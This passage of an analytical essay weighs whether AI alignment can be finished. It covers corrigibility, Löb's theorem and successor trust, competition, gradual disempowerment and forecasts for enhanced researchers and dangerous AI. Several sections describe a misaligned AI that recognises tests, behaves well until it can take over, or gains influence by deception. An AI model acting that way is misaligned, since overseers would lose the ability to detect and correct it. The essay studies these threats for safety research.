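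Critics have also doubted that the basin is wide, because an AI can change in an enormous number of ways and would have to remain corrigible after all of them. Defenders reply that training and self-modification probably change it in only a few of those ways. One commenter compared a corrigible AI to a space probe that receives new software by radio. Its operators can repair almost any fault, as long as they never send it a program that makes it ignore the radio.

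There is little evidence to settle this. Max Harms, who proposes making corrigibility an AI's only goal, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that essentially no empirical work had followed from his proposal. Nobody had trained a model this way or built a benchmark for it.

### Why an agent can't simply prove that its successor is safe

Mathematical proof would be better than hoping that errors correct themselves. If an AI could prove its successor safe before building it, *p* would be close to 1. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013) studied agents that approve building very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The most obvious design for such an agent fails because of a theorem in logic.

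If an agent acts only after proving that the action will serve its goal, it must also prove this before building a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system of logic. Like Deep Blue's programmers, it can't check every future action in advance, so it has to reason in general terms. It must reason that the successor will act only after proving that the action serves the goal, that whatever the successor proves is true, and that the successor's actions will therefore serve the goal. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes this as having to affirm in advance any judgement the second agent might make.

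The agent can't establish that whatever its successor proves is true. Since both use the same logic, it would have to prove that its own logic proves only truths. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 why this is impossible. If a consistent system of logic that includes basic arithmetic can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true" for some statement P, it can also prove P itself. A system that could prove this conditional for the statement "0 = 1" would therefore also prove that 0 = 1, making it inconsistent.

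The agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker logic. In one such series of logics, T₀ is ordinary arithmetic, T₁ is T₀ plus the assumption that everything T₀ proves is true, T₂ extends T₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent that reasons with T₅₀ can approve a successor that reasons with T₄₉, which can approve one that reasons with T₄₈. But the series ends after 50 generations, and each agent can prove less than the one that built it. This is a problem for a series of AI systems that are supposed to become more capable.

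Löb's theorem rules out a certain kind of guarantee about a successor, but it doesn't show that the successor would be dangerous. One way around it, discussed in the *Paradoxes* paper, is to let the second agent prove theorems but never act. Another is to forbid a self-modifying machine from rewriting certain parts of its code. Both suit the limited system of the third finish line better than a superintelligence that redesigns itself. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, reported that the positive results so far covered only limited kinds of agent, such as those that accept any outcome above a threshold instead of looking for the best one. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) later found the same difficulty in several standard logics of knowledge and belief, and proposed two new logics that avoid it.

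Other researchers have given up on certainty. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for agents that reason with probabilities. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) build on his observation in *Understanding Trust*. They consider agents that pick whichever action they would have wanted to commit to in advance, and sketch proofs that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The most realistic proof needs strong assumptions. Each modification can change what the agent does in only one situation and can't lead to further modifications. The agent must also know how good its best future choice will be without knowing what that choice is, which they compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They add that an agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was a good idea, because it never sees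 all of the consequences.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) aims only for approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. This is more realistic, but if somebody has to renew that trust at the end of each period, the small risks accumulate again.

None of this work is close to something an engineer could build from, as Demski and colleagues acknowledge about their own. Even a complete theory would solve only part of the problem. An agent with no incentive to change itself would preserve bad aims as reliably as good ones, so the researchers would still have to give the first system good aims.

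### Competition and the loss of human influence

Some people think that alignment would never be finished even if all the technical problems had solutions, because the pressure to abandon it would continue. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that evolution by natural selection requires only variation, some way of passing traits on, and differences in how widely variants spread, so it can happen without genes. AI development has all three, since companies try many designs, copy the successful ones and drop the rest. He expects competition between companies and between armies to favour systems that gain influence, including by deception, over systems that hold back.

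Even if every safe AI system stays perfectly aligned, less constrained systems could overtake them by growing slightly faster. If both groups start with equal resources, and the safe systems grow by 20% a year and the others by 25%, the others will have nearly eight times as much after 50 years. These numbers are invented, and the result assumes that nobody intervenes. If the safe systems and their owners start with most of the power, they can regulate the others or shut them down. They could also reduce the "alignment tax", the extra cost of making a system safe. Carlsmith points out that hardly anyone wants to lose control of their own AI, so careful developers may be able to win over careless ones by sharing evidence of danger and cheap safety methods. That seems right about accidental loss of control, but some developers will knowingly take the risk if they expect to lose otherwise.

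*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose control even if every AI does exactly what its owner asks. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems do most of the work, this need weakens, and people lose much of their bargaining power. A company that replaces its staff with AI is acting sensibly, and so is a government that relies on taxes from AI companies instead of taxes on wages. Losing influence in the economy makes it harder for people to protect their influence in politics and culture, and the reverse is also true.

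Carlsmith's definition of loss of control deliberately excludes cases where people hand over power voluntarily, without deception or coercion, even if the result is bad. He thinks discussions of alignment have too often confused whether AI systems will seize power with whether it would be good for them to have it. The distinction is useful, but it means that enhanced researchers could completely solve the problem he defines while ordinary people still lost their say over the future. Smarter researchers would not obviously prevent this, because it would result from everyone else's incentives. The two dangers can also combine, because an AI that later turns against people will find it much easier to seize power if it already runs the company's computer security or the police.

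### Is lasting control impossible in principle?

Others, prominently the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, go further and hold that nobody could control a superintelligence indefinitely. One argument for this view relies on Henry Rice's 1953 theorem, which implies that no procedure can correctly decide for *every* possible program whether it will behave in a given way. If "safe" describes how a program behaves, there can be no universal test for safety.

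Rice's theorem doesn't show that alignment is impossible, because researchers need only one safe design, not a test that works for all designs. Programmers already prove that particular programs behave correctly by writing them so that a proof is possible. The theorem does count against the hope of certifying an arbitrary AI after it has been trained, so it gives some support to MIRI's preference for building AI rather than growing it through training.

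Another argument is that anything with a chance of failing will fail if you wait long enough. This is the *pⁿ* calculation with unlimited generations, and the answer is again that the risk in each generation might shrink quickly enough for the sum to be finite. The argument also applies equally to a world without AI. A civilisation that lasts for a million years has to survive many dangers it can't eliminate, and nobody concludes that reducing them is pointless. *If Anyone Builds It* says that MIRI does not think alignment is unsolvable in principle.

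### Leaving the continuing work to AI

Defenders of the original argument can accept that alignment needs continual work but reply that aligned AI systems could do it instead of humans. Carlsmith most wants safe superintelligent systems to help make the next generation of AI safe, deal with careless developers, improve cooperation between governments and companies, and decide wisely what to do next. He argues that if even these systems could not work out how to build safe successors, humans would not have done any better.

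This is a good answer to the objection that each new generation brings new technical problems, because those who do the work become more capable along with the systems they work on. The human researchers would therefore not have to keep pace. It only partly answers the objection from competition. Aligned systems could make safety cheaper and help enforce rules, but only if they and their owners are powerful enough when the systems arrive. An aligned system that appears late in a race might have little influence over the outcome.

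Passing the work on to AI helps least with gradual disempowerment, because people lose their influence by handing over more and more of the work. An aligned AI adviser could warn them and suggest better institutions, and they might listen, but they might also find it easier to let the adviser decide. Carlsmith imagines people who still try to understand their situation and use AI systems as honest, wise assistants, but he admits that people may soon struggle to follow the choices AI systems make for them and be tempted to defer on everything else. If people want to keep a real say, they can't hand off completely, and in that sense their work never ends. The remaining work would be governing, which doesn't require anyone to be as clever as a superintelligence.

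All of this assumes that the first system in the series is aligned. If it only appears to be, a system that doesn't share its makers' aims will continue the work.

### How anyone would know that the work is done

The people who declare alignment solved will have to do so before the most important test. MIRI's *The Problem* compares this to deciding whether to give somebody great power after watching how they use power in a board game, when they know that it's a game and that you are watching. An AI that can't take over is likewise in a different situation from one that can, and a clever AI with bad aims would behave well until the first critical try, when it had a real opportunity to take over.

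A calculation shows why more testing might not help. Suppose researchers think there is a 50% chance that their system is aligned, and that an aligned system would pass every test. If each of 100 tests independently has a 5% chance of exposing a misaligned system, a misaligned system would pass all 100 only 0.6% of the time. A perfect record would raise the researchers' confidence above 99%. But suppose a misaligned system can usually recognise a test, and has a 95% chance of behaving well in all 100. A perfect record would raise their confidence to only 51%, and a thousand more tests of the same kind would add almost nothing.

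Gillen argues that the difficulty would remain even if the AI were not trying to deceive anyone. He imagines a shipbuilder who can test a new kind of cargo ship only on a lake, but must promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. The tests quickly reveal leaks and poor handling. Once these are fixed, the ship passes every test and the builder learns nothing more from the lake. The builder must still work out how the ocean differs from the lake and allow for it. The equivalent of the ocean for AI is the period after a system has run large research projects, improved itself and thought hard about its own aims. Developers have no good theory of how those changes affect behaviour. If they train a system not to repeat the faults they have seen, they can't tell whether they have removed the cause or only taught the system to pass the tests.

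Gillen concludes that repeated testing and fixing is nearly certain to fail, which is more than his argument can support. He imagines faults that would escape every test and roughly estimates how likely they are, but he admits that someone looking for faults may invent implausible ones. He also accepts that each fault developers fix improves the odds. Christiano expects evidence about corrigibility to arrive long before superintelligence and to carry over to later systems. If dangerous abilities develop gradually, several systems may be able to do serious but limited harm before any could cause a catastrophe humanity couldn't recover from, and people would learn from those earlier systems. MIRI replies that many of the relevant problems don't appear at capability levels where failure is survivable.

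The possible goals for alignment work differ in how much must go right on the critical try. A superintelligence meant to modify itself without limit must stay aligned under conditions that nobody can reproduce beforehand. People can hand off alignment work in stages, checking one kind of work after another before they stop, though they must still judge the last stage without a full test. A limited system has a narrower job, so its makers can test it under conditions closer to those it will meet. But a system powerful enough to stop every other AI project may also be powerful enough to take over, in which case its makers face a critical try too.

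Enhanced researchers could matter most in getting alignment right on the first critical try. Engineers sometimes succeed at the first attempt, as with spacecraft that land on other planets, because they understand the physics well enough to predict conditions they have never tested. Enhanced researchers would need an equally reliable theory of minds, and would need to know that it was reliable. A long halt to AI development would give companies and governments a reason to accept a solution that only looked complete. The researchers could postpone the critical try while they searched for flaws, but they might never be able to show anyone else that none remained.

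## Forecasts of when enhanced researchers and dangerous AI would arrive

Enhanced researchers can postpone the first critical try only if they are at work before somebody else makes it. That depends on their lead time, the years from today until an enhancement method has produced working researchers. Lead time includes developing the method, waiting for the enhanced people to grow up or recover, and training them to do research. Comparisons that count only the laboratory work can make a method seem much faster than it is.

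### Germline enhancement

Germline enhancement has the most detailed plan. Its most active advocate is Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (tsvibt), who co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, a non-profit that promotes human genetic engineering. Undark (2026) reported that people at a gathering organised by the project wanted to spare children from disease and also to engineer smarter, stronger children.

In his overview of methods, tsvibt divides the development work into four tasks: knowing which genome to aim for, making a cell that has it, finding out which chemical marks on the DNA let such a cell grow into a healthy baby, and giving the cell those marks. The marks control which genes are active. He thinks existing polygenic scores are good enough for the first task and that the second is probably not very hard. Nobody fully understands the other two, and he calls the last one the main bottleneck.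 It matters because wrong marks can leave a cloned animal sick or disabled even though it started with a good genome.

One way to make the cell is to edit stem cells repeatedly with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Another is iterated meiotic selection. Meiosis, the process that makes eggs and sperm, shuffles a person's two sets of chromosomes into one. If laboratories could trigger it in cultured cells, they could pick the resulting cells with the best scores, combine them in pairs and repeat. This would allow many generations of selection without producing any children. tsvibt estimates very roughly that, once someone has learned to trigger meiosis this way, the method could move the score by more than ten standard deviations in a few months for $100,000.

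The enhancement clinics can offer today is much weaker. Denecke and Korpan's *How to Make Superbabies* (2025) describes how the start-up Heliospect quietly began offering genetic selection to couples who had produced several embryos through IVF (in vitro fertilisation). The best of ten embryos has a genetic score about 1.5 standard deviations above the group's mean on average, and siblings' scores vary about 0.7 times as much as those of the whole population. If the correlation between score and IQ is about one third, a rough calculation suggests that choosing the best embryo raises expected IQ by five or six points. "Strong" amplification, as tsvibt defines it, is a gain of 30 to 50 points.

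tsvibt has guessed that well-funded developers would need five to ten years to get from one to the other. He was vaguer in a funding application, Manifund's *Accelerating strong human germline genomic engineering to make lots of geniuses*, where he wrote only that he thought it unlikely that the technology would prove infeasible in the next 5 to 20 years. Others expect it to take longer. A commenter on the Connected Ideas Project who works on heritable gene editing thought that growing eggs and sperm in the laboratory, one possible way past the bottleneck, was still 10 to 20 years off.

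The law professor Hank Greely is far more pessimistic. Stanford Law School's *The Billionaire Broligarchs Want to Live Forever* (2026) quotes him as saying that nobody can edit genes for intelligence or will be able to for at least a hundred years, because changing a single gene could be catastrophic. That danger is real if an editing tool cuts in the wrong place or creates a mutation nobody has seen before. The objection is weaker when applied to selecting among variants that millions of healthy people already carry, although nobody knows what happens when one person carries an extreme number of them.

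Most of these estimates allow more time for childhood than for developing the technology. tsvibt allows 15 to 20 years for childhood. A commenter on his post *New cause area* (2026) objected that an enhanced person born today would not be an active researcher for at least 20 to 25 years. That figure seems more realistic, because it includes training. Even von Neumann was 22 when he received his doctorate, and Einstein was 26 when he published special relativity. Enhanced children might learn faster, but alignment has no settled body of knowledge for them to learn.

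By tsvibt's figures, the first enhanced adults would therefore be ready in 20 to 30 years, between 2046 and 2056. If we replace tsvibt's 15 to 20 years with the commenter's 20 to 25, the range becomes 2051 to 2061. If lab-grown eggs and sperm are also needed and take 10 to 20 years, it becomes 2056 to 2071.

### What the law forbids

Most countries with a policy on starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo forbid it. China imprisoned the scientist He Jiankui after he announced in 2018 that he had edited the embryos of twin girls. In 2025, several cell and gene therapy organisations called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. If governments respected it and a safe method was ready the day it ended, the first researchers edited as embryos would start work between about 2055 and 2060. In the United States, according to the Connected Ideas Project commenter, the National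 Institutes of Health doesn't fund such work and the Food and Drug Administration offers no clear path to approval.

tsvibt replies that these rules mainly concern editing, and that lawmakers adopted them largely because present editing tools are unsafe. He prefers methods that select among natural variants, and the rules might not cover those. He admits that governments could extend the bans, and that many countries already restrict the use of polygenic scores to choose embryos. He estimates that around 45% of the public would accept genetic choices to prevent disease and 30% to increase intelligence.

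Work on disease could still shorten the lead time. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the Manhattan Project, an embryo-editing start-up, draws the line at disease prevention, according to its co-founder, but gave no timeline. Apart from the choice of genes, however, nearly all of the technology would be the same for intelligence, so tsvibt expects parents who want healthy children to pay for much of its development. This is one of the better arguments for the germline route, since few people would invest in it just to supply alignment researchers in the 2050s.

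Regulators might also want evidence from the first children before they allow many more. Waiting until those children were ten would delay a large group by a decade. tsvibt thinks a full test is probably unnecessary, because billions of people already show what the variants do. Critics answer that these people show only the effects of small differences, and that the side effects of larger ones could take decades to appear. tsvibt says the gains look proportional up to about two standard deviations, but he recently described his goal as letting parents have children with an average IQ of around 175. That is nearly five standard deviations above the mean, though lower than the 205 he named earlier.

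### Adult gene editing and brain implants

Methods that work on adults don't require waiting for a child to grow up, and a volunteer who already does alignment research needs little further training. But these methods are harder to develop. *Significantly enhancing adult intelligence with gene editing* (2023), also by Denecke and Korpan, proposes putting intelligence-related variants into the brain cells of living people. One commenter estimated that proving the idea in mice would take 10 to 20 years and perhaps $5–10 million, and was not sure that this was pessimistic enough. The reply put the cost of bringing a treatment to market at tens of millions of dollars.

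Doctors already edit cells from patients' blood and livers. Editing brain cells is harder because the skull and the blood–brain barrier, which keeps most substances in the blood out of brain tissue, obstruct delivery. The treatment would also have to make many changes in a large share of the cells. In *SFF's HSEE grant round* (2026), tsvibt asks anyone with a good way to speed up work on delivery to contact him. A participant in *What does LessWrong/EA think of human intelligence*, a discussion prompted by Yudkowsky's 2023 call to enhance adults, suggested using viruses that can cross the barrier. The participant also wondered whether the relevant genes act only before birth or in childhood, in which case changing them later would achieve little.

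Mouse studies can show that a treatment is safe and reaches the brain, but not that it makes people better at solving hard problems. If human trials took another five to ten years, the first effective treatments would arrive between 2041 and 2056, assuming the approach works at all. Patients might then need months or years to develop the new ways of thinking that the treatment made possible.

Brain implants already let some paralysed people control computers. tsvibt doubts that connecting a brain to a computer would much improve creative problem-solving, because nobody knows how to program the computer to do its part. He is more hopeful about using electrodes to add connections between distant parts of the same brain. Existing implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections, and he thinks a large effect would probably require more than a million. Electrodes also kill more neurons than they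 record from, which is tolerable with a thousand electrodes but not with a million.

He expects each tenfold increase in the number of connections to take several years. If each takes three to five years and implants need two or three, they will reach a million connections between 2032 and 2041. Researchers would then have to discover which connections help, and surgeons would have to persuade healthy people to have the operation. Linking two people's brains might need about a hundredth as many connections, so it could be possible sooner. tsvibt thinks this is worth trying but isn't sure it would offer much more than conversation.

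### Why proponents disagree about the fastest route

Yudkowsky has favoured enhancing adults, at least partly because children take too long to grow up. tsvibt accepts this reasoning and says he would work on adults if he knew of a method likely to succeed within a couple of decades. He doubts that anyone has such a method, mainly because of the data.

Geneticists can compare the genes and test scores of huge numbers of living people to learn which variants matter, without experimenting on anyone. No such dataset exists for changes to adult brains. A researcher who tries a treatment on one volunteer and waits a year has a single data point, and even that may be unreliable, because people get better at intelligence tests with practice. If an effective method takes eight rounds of redesign and testing, each with two years of preparation and one of assessment, development lasts 24 years, about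 as long as raising a researcher from birth.

Adult brains are also less able to compensate for a genetic change than a growing child's, because they have already lost many of their connections and much of their flexibility. *SFF's HSEE grant round* mentions research on returning neurons to a more childlike state, but tsvibt worries that this could damage what a person has learned and cause mental illness.

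Supporters of adult enhancement answer that testing an enhancement on an adult can show results within a year, which is still much faster than waiting for a child to grow up. They add that adults can consent, which makes the research easier to defend politically. Both replies are reasonable, and the first would be decisive if someone could run many trials at once. tsvibt agrees that money might change the answer, and says he would probably join an adult enhancement programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

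No such programme exists. The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant round that tsvibt wrote about was due to distribute $2–4 million in 2026 across all kinds of human enhancement. By the commenter's estimate, the whole sum would not pay for the mouse experiments alone. Much of the science is also at an early stage. *Overview of some biotech-based adult intelligence* (2025) surveys changes that might produce genius-level adults, but without research into how to carry them out.

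### Uploads

Whole brain emulation would change these calculations more than any other method. An emulation of an experienced researcher would not have to grow up or train, and on fast enough computers it could think faster than a person. Two years would be far too short for germline enhancement, but one emulated scientist running at 30 times human speed might do 60 years of research in that time, which is more than a full career.

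The speed-up applies only to thinking. If an ordinary reviewer took a week to check a proof, the emulation would experience a 30-week wait. If a tenth of the work has to happen at normal speed, because it involves experiments or discussions with biological people, the work as a whole would go only about eight times faster, and the emulation would do about 15 years of research in the two years. The first emulations may also run more slowly than a human brain if computing power is scarce.

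The date when brain emulation will arrive is very uncertain. A commenter on tsvibt's overview cited an estimate from the prediction market site Manifold that there is a 48% chance of it by 2039. The reply was that such markets are weak evidence about anything more than a year away, because participants do better by betting on questions that will be settled soon. Scientists have mapped the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, but a human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many. A wiring map also leaves out much of what neurons do. According to tsvibt, researchers partly understand processes in a neuron that last less than a second but know little about those that last longer than about five seconds, and thinking depends on these longer processes.

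tsvibt is against funding this route mainly because he thinks it is dangerous. Scientists will not go straight from no emulation to a complete one. They will first understand particular types of cell or the rules by which some part of the brain learns, and AI developers could use that knowledge in systems that have no human motives. On this view, research towards emulation does harm until it succeeds completely, and most projects will stop somewhere before that.

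Using machine learning to fill gaps in knowledge of the brain would also make value drift more likely. If researchers can't measure how some part of the brain works, they can train a substitute until the whole system performs well. But training something useful is much easier than training something that works like a human brain. The result might resemble a person for half a minute and then slowly become something else as its inhuman parts learned.

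The opposing argument is that some of the research is fairly safe, because better brain scanners might help emulation without helping AI developers much. Good models of individual neurons would be more useful to those developers. Others doubt that scanning research would stay safe for long, because developers could train AI systems to imitate the scans. A single secret project could in principle withhold all its results until it had a complete emulation, but it would have to stay secret for many years.

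AI developers have made rapid progress without understanding the brain. If the same methods can get them to dangerous AI, partial emulations would not bring the date forward by much. The danger is considerable, though, if developers are missing an idea that the brain could supply, as someone sceptical of short timelines might suspect. tsvibt's opposition to emulation therefore fits well with his doubts about present-day AI.

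### When dangerous AI might arrive

The best-known AI forecasts are for milestones that might come shortly before the deadline for solving alignment or many years before it, rather than for the deadline itself.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is known for *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and superintelligence arrives around the end of 2027. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, three of its members, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), estimated that the length of task AI systems can complete was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. The measure comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a system completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which it tested in March 2026, at 16 hours or more.

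If the doubling continued from 16 hours, AI systems would manage tasks that take a person a working month by about the middle of 2027, and tasks that take a working year in the second half of 2028. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. A system that fails half of its year-long projects might not be able to overpower humanity, although it could do a great deal of AI research.

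In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI gives a target rather than a forecast, aiming to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It says it met an earlier goal in September 2026 with an "automated research intern" that, under human direction, does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Companies have reasons to announce ambitious targets, but OpenAI can also put a great deal of money and computing power towards this one.

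Metaculus is a site that combines the predictions of many volunteers. On 26 July 2026, about 1,800 forecasters there put the arrival of "weakly general AI" in August 2028. To qualify, one system must pass a handful of tests, including a conversation test and one that involves playing an old video game. About 1,900 forecasters put the "first general AI system" in October 2032. That system must pass harder tests, including a long conversation with expert judges and physically assembling a model car. A dangerous system might not need robotic hands, so it could arrive before October 2032.

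The Forecasting Research Institute reports much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It asked a panel of experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel's median estimate was an 80% chance that most of its members would agree this had happened before 2100. If it does happen by then, the experts' median year is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047.

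Those years are conditional on such AI arriving this century. If there is an 80% chance that it does, and half of that chance falls before 2050, the chance by 2050 is about 40%. The year by which the experts think such AI is more likely than not to exist is therefore somewhat later than 2050. However, the definition is demanding enough to exclude a system that is the world's best hacker and AI researcher but a mediocre judge or novelist.

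### The dispute over short timelines

tsvibt accepts that dangerous AI may come soon. In the second part of his essay on the risks of enhancement, tsvibt assumes a substantial probability of AGI within 10 years and a substantial probability of none for many decades. He objects to confidence, which *New cause area* describes as putting more than an 80% chance on AGI within 15 years.

He argues that present-day AI has advanced quickly by learning skills from an enormous record of human work, and is good at roughly the things that record contains many examples of. Humans can learn from far fewer examples and invent useful concepts that the record lacks. If copying explains most of the recent progress, that progress is weak evidence of how soon AI will learn to do the same. He adds that using AI to write code won't speed up the most important research very much, because that research is limited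 by a lack of ideas.

Several developments count against tsvibt's view. One is reinforcement learning, in which a system practises tasks and developers reward its successes. As one critic pointed out, whoever sets the task need not know how to solve it, so a system can acquire skills that no human demonstrated. Another is the rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. According to the ARC Prize Foundation (2026), which runs the test, the best AI system scored about 0.5% when the test was released in March 2026. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under comparable conditions. The puzzles are meant to measure how well a system learns something new, which is close to the ability tsvibt thinks is missing. Developers may have trained on similar puzzles, but someone who explained AI systems' abilities as copying would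 not have expected such a rapid rise.

AI systems have also produced new mathematics. When a reader listed achievements like these, tsvibt answered that he didn't believe he had ever expressed much scepticism about AI proving theorems, solving ARC puzzles or hacking computers. That may well be true, but it doesn't tell us which achievement would change his mind before AGI arrived. He could reasonably point to an AI founding a new field of research, but by then there might be little time left before AGI.

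In an intermediate view, the same critic suggested that AI systems of around 2031 might learn to set their own training tasks and build their successors without human help. But they would acquire deep new skills only as fast as developers can train new models, which is much slower than an AI thinks. Fully automated AI research could then go on for years before humans or AIs found a way to make it fast. If so, the milestones that OpenAI and the AI Futures Project are watching could arrive on time and still leave some time before AI becomes dangerous.

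Even if tsvibt is right, his claim supports germline enhancement less than it may seem to, because someone could reject an 80% chance of AGI within 15 years and still think the chance is 70%. Enhanced children would also need more than 15 years to become researchers, and tsvibt says germline enhancement is almost totally useless if AGI comes within 15 years. He thinks a halt to AI development is important whether or not timelines are short, and that it would be partly wasted if nobody used it to develop a lasting solution.

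### The two sets of dates

The table counts time from late 2026. All the dates assume no halt to AI development, and the dates for enhancement also assume that someone pays for the work and that governments permit it.

| Event | Basis of the estimate | Date |
|---|---|---|
| **Enhanced researchers** | | |
| Germline enhancement, optimistic | 5–10 years of development, 15–20 of childhood | 2046–2056 |
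| Germline enhancement, slower | 10–20 years for lab-grown eggs and sperm, 20–25 of childhood and training | 2056–2071 |
| Adult gene editing | 10–20 years to prove in mice, 5–10 of trials in people | 2041–2056, if it works |
| Brain implants with a million connections | Two or three tenfold increases at 3–5 years each | 2032–2041, benefit unknown |
| Whole brain emulation | Manifold estimate | 48% by 2039 |
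| **Advanced AI** | | |
| Automated AI researcher | OpenAI's target | March 2028 |
| "Weakly general AI" | Metaculus | August 2028 |
| Year-long tasks, completed half the time | AI Futures Project's doubling time, continued from METR's 16 hours | Second half of 2028 |
| "First general AI system" | Metaculus | October 2032 |
| AI better than strong professionals in all mainly non-physical jobs | Forecasting Research Institute's panel, if it happens before 2100 | 2047 (superforecasters), 2050 (experts) |

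The estimates for enhancement deserve little trust as predictions. They come from a small number of people, many of them advocates, and nobody has a record of predicting such technology correctly. In his overview, tsvibt introduces the table comparing the methods by repeating that he made the numbers up. If Anyone Builds It also disclaims expertise in the biotechnology. The dates are more likely to be too early than too late, because methods can fail and governments can ban them.

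The AI forecasts rest on much more data, but the data are test results, and people disagree about how success in a test relates to the power to do harm. AI progress has also come sooner than forecasters expected. The Forecasting Research Institute says in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is a reason to put less weight on 2050, the date most favourable to germline enhancement.

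The length of childhood is the most dependable number in the table. Better funding and AI tools could shorten the development of germline enhancement, but the children would still have to grow up. Halving tsvibt's five to ten years of development would reduce his total only from 20–30 years to about 18–25. The adult methods and emulation have no such fixed delay, so AI that was good at biology could bring them forward by much more. Developers would have to build that AI without also speeding up the arrival of the dangerous AI that would end the time available to solve alignment.

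## Calculations of how long the window must stay open

If an enhancement method has a lead time of *L* years and the alignment research that follows takes *R* years, the method is fast enough only if nobody builds dangerous AI for *T* = *L* + *R* years from today. A halt that starts in 2031 covers only the later part of that period, so dangerous AI would also have to stay unbuilt until the halt begins.

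Nobody knows when somebody would build dangerous AI, but people can estimate the risk for each year. The hazard rate, *h*, is the chance that somebody builds it in a given year if nobody has built it before. If *h* is constant, the chance that nobody builds it in one year is 1 − *h*, and the chance that nobody builds it in *T* years is (1 − *h*)ᵀ. This is the earlier calculation about successive generations of AI, with years in place of generations.

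Suppose, for illustration, that developers need 8 years to produce a germline method, the children need 20 years to grow up and train, and the research takes another 15, for a total of 43 years. The window has an 11% chance of staying open that long if the hazard rate is 5% a year, and a 65% chance if it is 1%. An adult method that took 30 years in all, including the research, would raise those chances to 21% and 74%.

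| Years needed in all | *h* = 1% | *h* = 2% | *h* = 5% | *h* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 67% | 36% | 12% |
| 30 | 74% | 55% | 21% | 4% |
| 43 | 65% | 42% | 11% | 1% |
| 60 | 55% | 30% | 5% | 0.2% |

When *h* is small, these chances depend almost entirely on *h* multiplied by *T*. Cutting the hazard rate by a fifth therefore helps about as much as cutting the total time by a fifth. For an even chance of lasting 43 years, the hazard rate can be no higher than 1.6% a year. For a 90% chance, it can be no higher than about 0.25% a year, or one failure every 400 years.

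The forecasts of AI progress imply very different hazard rates. Metaculus forecasters expect the "first general AI system" in October 2032, six years from now. If the hazard rate is constant, a 50% chance of arrival within six years implies a rate of about 11% a year and a chance below 1% that the window stays open for 43 years. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave their own milestone roughly a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, which implies a rate of about 2% a year and a 40% chance that the window stays open for 43 years. Anyone who treats the Metaculus date as the deadline for alignment needs a halt that cuts the hazard rate to about a seventh of its present level to have even odds of keeping the window open that long.

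### When the hazard rate changes or is unknown

Assuming a constant hazard rate simplifies the arithmetic but may be badly wrong. Suppose there is a 50% chance that present methods produce dangerous AI within ten years, and that if they don't, progress stalls and the hazard rate drops to 1% a year. The window then has a 36% chance of staying open for 43 years. With a constant hazard rate and the same 50% chance in the first decade, it would have only a 5% chance. A falling hazard rate probably better fits tsvibt's view that AGI could well come within ten years but could also take many decades.

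Under a halt, the risk would more likely rise with time, as chips get cheaper and more people learn how to use them. If the hazard rate starts at 0.5% and grows by a twentieth each year, the window has an 85% chance of lasting 20 years but a little under a 50% chance of lasting 43 years. About three-fifths of the total hazard falls in the last 15 years, when the enhanced researchers are at work.

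People are also unsure what the hazard rate is. Suppose it is equally likely to be 1% or 10%. The window then has a 33% chance of lasting 43 years, nearly all of it from the possibility that the rate is 1%. Using the average rate of 5.5% would incorrectly give a 9% chance. So someone who thinks that AI will probably arrive soon, but isn't too sure, can still have a reason to fund slow enhancement methods, even though the money will do almost nothing if AI does arrive soon.

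### What an earlier solution is worth

tsvibt calculates how much total risk falls if a solution arrives in 40 years instead of 50, aiming to show that enhancement is useful even if AI is likely to arrive soon. The earlier solution makes a difference only if dangerous AI would otherwise have arrived between those two dates. At an annual hazard rate of 5%, the world has a 12.9% chance of reaching year 40 without dangerous AI and a 7.7% chance of reaching year 50, so the earlier solution cuts the risk by about 5 percentage points. At 10%, the chances are 1.5% and 0.5%, and the reduction is about 1 point.

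The gain is about 6 percentage points at a hazard rate of 1% a year, peaks at 8 points at about 2.2%, and then falls. It is small at very low rates because the world would probably have reached year 50 anyway, and at very high rates because disaster would probably have come before year 40.

*The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022), on tsvibt's blog, gives a more detailed model. In this model, nothing happens for 20 years after an enhancement method exists. The enhanced researchers must then complete ten successive stages of inquiry, each taking two years on average. At a hazard rate of 5%, having the method in 5 years instead of 10 cuts the risk by 2.3 percentage points, and having it in 10 years instead of 20 cuts it by 3.2. At a rate of 3%, having it in 10 years instead of 15 cuts the risk by 3.1 points.

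These differences are between two small chances. In the same model, if the method arrives in ten years, the researchers have about an 8% chance of finishing in time when the hazard rate is 5%, and about a 22% chance when it is 3%. Starting sooner still matters a lot if the alternative is extinction, but a civilisation that relied on this plan alone would most likely fail.

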